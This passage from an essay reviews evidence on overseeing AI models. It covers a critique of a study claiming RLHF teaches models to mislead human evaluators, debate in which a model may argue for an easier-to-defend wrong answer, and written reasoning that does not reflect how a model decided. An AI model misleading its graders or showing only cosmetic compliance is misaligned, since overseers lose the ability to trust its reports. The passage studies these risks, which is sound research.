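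Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found what they consider major bugs in the original paper's training. The model received only the beginning of each text, which was often too little to answer the question. The reward model received none of the text, so it could score answers only on whether they sounded right. When they fixed these problems for one of the experiments and used a newer model, training made the answers more accurate.

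They then left the text out again but kept the newer model. The model's accuracy was lower, but training no longer reduced it, so the missing text was not the whole cause of the original result. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. The original researchers replied that people with little time can't check a long source either.

That describes some graders reasonably well. The original experiment is therefore still a useful warning about rewarding answers that nobody can check, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training on human approval makes models more misleading.

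A 2024 study by Kirchner and others, which Recchia and colleagues describe, offers a closer counterpart to having to justify oneself. The researchers trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could verify. Its solutions were easier to check than those of a model trained only to be correct, but it got slightly fewer answers right. This resembles the forecasting result, though the cause may differ.

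Recchia and colleagues also warn about debate, a method in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. If a model recognises the right answer from patterns it can't describe, it may do better by arguing for an answer that is easier to defend. People who had to justify their choices made a similar mistake when a decoy made one option easier to defend. But in experiments so far, debate has generally helped judges more than hearing a single model argue for an assigned answer.

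### Making overseers check

People who supervise machines often fail to check them. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka gave a simulated flying task to 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another 6. The students with the aid knew it could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

They still missed an average of 2.4 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without the aid, and followed an average of 3.9 of the 6 wrong instructions. They thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so they did not trust it blindly. Students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

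Accountability can reduce these mistakes. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies of accountability with automated systems. In one, published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both are closer to outcome accountability than to process accountability, so the study offers little support for asking overseers only to document their checks.

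According to Wilkins, the other study, by Shah and Bliss in 2017, also found that accountability reduced errors. But professionals may respond less. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding airline pilots accountable in a flight simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked the automation more, but they may have been more careful people already.

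Wilkins's own experiment is hard to interpret. Forty people played a game with an automated partner, and half of them expected an interview about it afterward. The two groups differed on 3 of 11 measures. But the researcher told the group not expecting an interview that he was not collecting data, so the differences may come from whether people thought anyone was recording them.

Experiments with current AI assistants that vary the overseer's accountability are hard to find. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied only the form of help. On 122 difficult questions, one form raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The researchers interpret this gap as overreliance, but it may just mean that good advice helps more than bad advice, since people did not do worse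 when the AI was wrong.

The researchers also had people answer separate parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers directly. This seemed to reduce the risk of overreliance, but where the AI was right, people scored 25 points lower than with the other form of help. Hiding a model's answer can therefore deprive people of useful information.

A developer could hold graders accountable for accuracy by mixing solutions with known mistakes into the ones they grade. She would soon know how many of these mistakes each grader had caught, and over many solutions luck would matter little. This would also reveal graders who write careful-sounding comments without checking anything.

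### Anxiety, respect and embarrassment

Some explanations of the human results have no clear counterpart in models. Outcome accountability may make people anxious and rigid, an interview may make them feel respected, and admitting a mistake may embarrass them. Evidence that similar reactions affect a model's accuracy is hard to find.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that inducing emotions in models reversed up to 20 per cent of their yes-or-no moral judgments, with larger effects on less capable models. But the experiment did not test whether expecting evaluation has an effect like anxiety. Researchers could test that by giving a model the same problems with a respectful request for its reasoning, a threat of harsh scoring, or neither. Even if the answers changed, the model might only be imitating how people write under pressure.

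### Citing the human studies for process supervision

Anyone who cites experiments on people to support process supervision needs to identify why the people did better. If they did better because an interview made them feel respected, the result is no reason to grade a model's steps. If they did better because they used rules more systematically, a model might do the same, but that would help only where the rules work. In the vehicle task, a grader who liked clear general rules would have rewarded the reasoning that got two vehicles out of ten wrong.

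Most of those experiments also let people choose their own method, whereas process supervision gives a model feedback on which steps are good. Tutoring programs that correct each step are a closer comparison. But a student usually uses the corrected step to get the answer, and a model may not. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning is often not what produced its answer. Training could then lead to cosmetic compliance, in which the written steps improve but the decision doesn't.

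Experiments on models, such as those by Uesato, Lightman and their colleagues, are better evidence for process supervision than any study of people. But these experiments used mathematics, where a step is usually clearly right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that it is still an open question whether a model trained to judge such steps can find errors in medicine or law.
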